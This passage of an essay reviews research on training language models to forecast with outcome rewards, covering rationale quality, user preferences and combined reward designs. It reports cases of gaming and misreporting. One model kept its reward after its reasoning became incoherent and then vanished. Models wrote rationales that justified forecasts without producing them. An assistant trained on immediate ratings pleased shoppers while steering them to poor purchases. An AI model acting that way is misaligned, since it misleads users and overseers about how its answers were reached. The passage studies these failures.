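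### What happens to the explanation

Two rationales for the same question that both end in 70% get the same reward, even if one starts from a sound base rate and the other from an invented precedent. Training on outcomes improves the reasoning only where better reasoning leads to a more accurate forecast.

Chandak and colleagues saved OpenForecaster's answers at several points in its training, including those to a question about which country would face a new 25% American tariff by 30 July 2025. Its first answer was South Korea, with a probability of 85%, based mainly on one article about smartphones. Halfway through training, the answer was still South Korea, but the probability was 60% and the response mentioned other candidates. By the end, the probability had fallen to 30%, and the rationale included the fact that none of the articles confirmed an announcement. The correct answer was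 India, which the model never chose, but its penalty fell from 0.72 to 0.09 because it gave its wrong answer a lower probability.

Other faults remained after training. Asked when New York would certify the results of its 24 June primary election, the trained model wrote that certification usually takes two to six weeks, then guessed 15 August, more than seven weeks after the election. The correct date was 15 July. Because the model had given its guess a probability of only 20%, the penalty was 0.04. The reward didn't depend on the rationale, where a careful reader would have noticed the mistake.

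Training on resolved outcomes can also make a model's written reasoning incoherent. After Turtel and colleagues removed the division that had caused extreme forecasts, some of the model's reasoning switched between English and Chinese or broke into fragments. They added an automatic check that took away reward for gibberish, stray foreign text or a missing explanation. This reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), one model's reasoning became incoherent partway through training, and then the model stopped writing any. It was still rewarded, because the reward depended only on the final answer and its format. Models first trained on written examples of reasoning were more likely to keep producing readable explanations.

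The rationale a model gives for a 70% forecast may read well but not be what produced the number. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tested whether reasoning models' written reasoning affects the answer and whether it is enough to reach the answer. Training on outcomes alone could raise accuracy without ensuring either.

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) found evidence of such rationalising in forecasts. Researchers asked models about events whose outcomes might be in their training data and told them to ignore anything from after a certain date. Models trained to reason at length wrote explanations that seemed to follow the instruction best, yet their forecasts differed the most from those of models trained before the outcome was known. The paper suggests that reinforcement learning teaches models to justify predictions instead of deriving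 them openly. But the study compared different kinds of model, so it can't show that this training was the cause, and it is even weaker evidence about training on forecasts in particular.

Xu and colleagues note that such mismatches are especially hard to detect in forecasting, since nobody knows the outcome when they read the rationale. Training on outcomes may therefore give users good reason to trust an assistant's number more, but not its explanation.

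### Whether users would like the result

None of the four experiments measured what users thought of the trained models, and it isn't clear that users would like them. Someone who asks which country will face a tariff may prefer "South Korea, 85%" to a 30% guess with caveats. The students in Price and Stone's experiments favoured the more extreme adviser, and a company that compared the models before and after training in a short user trial might well pick the worse forecaster.

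But Gaertig and Simmons found that people accept uncertain advice when the adviser doesn't sound unsure, so whether people accept a forecast could depend heavily on its wording. An assistant can say firmly, for example, that no country has more than about a 30% chance. Training on outcomes also makes some forecasts bolder. In one of OpenForecaster's successes, its answer about who would lead the Tour de France after the eighth stage changed from the wrong rider at 10% to the right one at 60%.

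The company's choice also depends on how long it waits before asking for ratings. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared an assistant trained on immediate ratings with one trained on ratings given in hindsight. The assistants gave shopping advice rather than forecasts. In the main test, 200 people had to choose, from products with hidden features, one that met a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. They rated the assistant before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

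| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

At first, people liked the honest assistant almost as much as the other one, which often led them to buy products that didn't meet their needs. This is encouraging for calibrated forecasts, but these shoppers soon found out the truth, while someone who asks about a distant event may never return to check.

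### Combining outcomes with people's judgments

Developers can train on both outcomes and ratings. Outcomes could determine the reward for the numerical forecast, while people rate the clarity of the explanation. But if those ratings depend on the forecast, they can undo the benefit of a proper score.

Suppose users like confident answers, so that each extra 10 percentage points adds 0.02 to the reward. For an event with a 70% chance, the average reward is then −0.21 − (*p* − 0.7)² + 0.2*p*, which is highest at *p* = 0.8. Even this mild preference would train the model to overstate the chance by 10 points. A developer could avoid this by asking raters to compare only explanations that end in the same probability. The raters might still favour long explanations or invented details, but their choices would no longer raise the forecast probability.

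Researchers have tested only parts of this design. Turtel and colleagues used a combined reward that penalized gibberish, but a program took the place of the human raters. Ye and colleagues added a reward for correct formatting and proved that it doesn't change which forecasts are best, as long as the model can always produce the correct format. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* reports that adding rewards for its two properties made models' reasoning more faithful and easier to verify. None of these studies tested whether ordinary users found the explanations clearer, or whether clearer explanations helped them judge forecasts.

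Another approach rewards good research habits using a checklist that developers can apply immediately. Han and colleagues describe Echo, a live forecasting system that learns this way. They object that such rewards are only indirectly related to whether the forecasts come true. Training on the composite score has the same weakness.

The hindsight method of Liang and colleagues is harder to apply to forecasts than to shopping. During training, a language model simulated the customer's decision and its consequences and then rated the assistant, so no real people had to live with bad purchases. The assistant couldn't earn a better rating by raising false hopes, because the simulated result didn't depend on what it had said. But the simulation had access to a table of the products' real features, and no such table exists for next year's elections.

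If the simulator draws future events from the same beliefs as the assistant, it will repeat the assistant's mistakes. Suppose both give an event a 90% chance when the true chance is 70%. The event will happen in 90% of the simulated futures, so the feedback will reinforce the wrong estimate. Simulated hindsight could therefore discourage an assistant from giving a restaurant owner a rosier forecast than its own estimate, but it couldn't show that the estimate was wrong. Liang and colleagues tested the method on shopping, restaurant recommendations and course advice, not on probability forecasts.

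Asking users to rate a forecast after the outcome is known would add new information, but people who check only whether the outcome it favored happened would rate forecasts of 70% and 90% the same. A program should calculate the score, and users could rate what they can judge better, such as whether the forecast answered their question.

An assistant could also show users the results of its past forecasts. It might usefully report, for example, that it had given a 60–80% chance to 240 company takeovers and that 168 of them happened. In experiments by Sah and colleagues, people who saw how accurate an adviser had been gave their lowest ratings to confident advisers who were wrong, so some users would probably make use of such a record. Showing the record would also give companies a commercial reason to train on outcomes. But participants in those experiments saw advisers who were always right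 or always wrong, and researchers haven't yet tested whether a realistic record helps people choose between two decent AI forecasters. A record also wouldn't help with questions that outcome-based training leaves out, such as what would happen if the user took a job they end up turning down.
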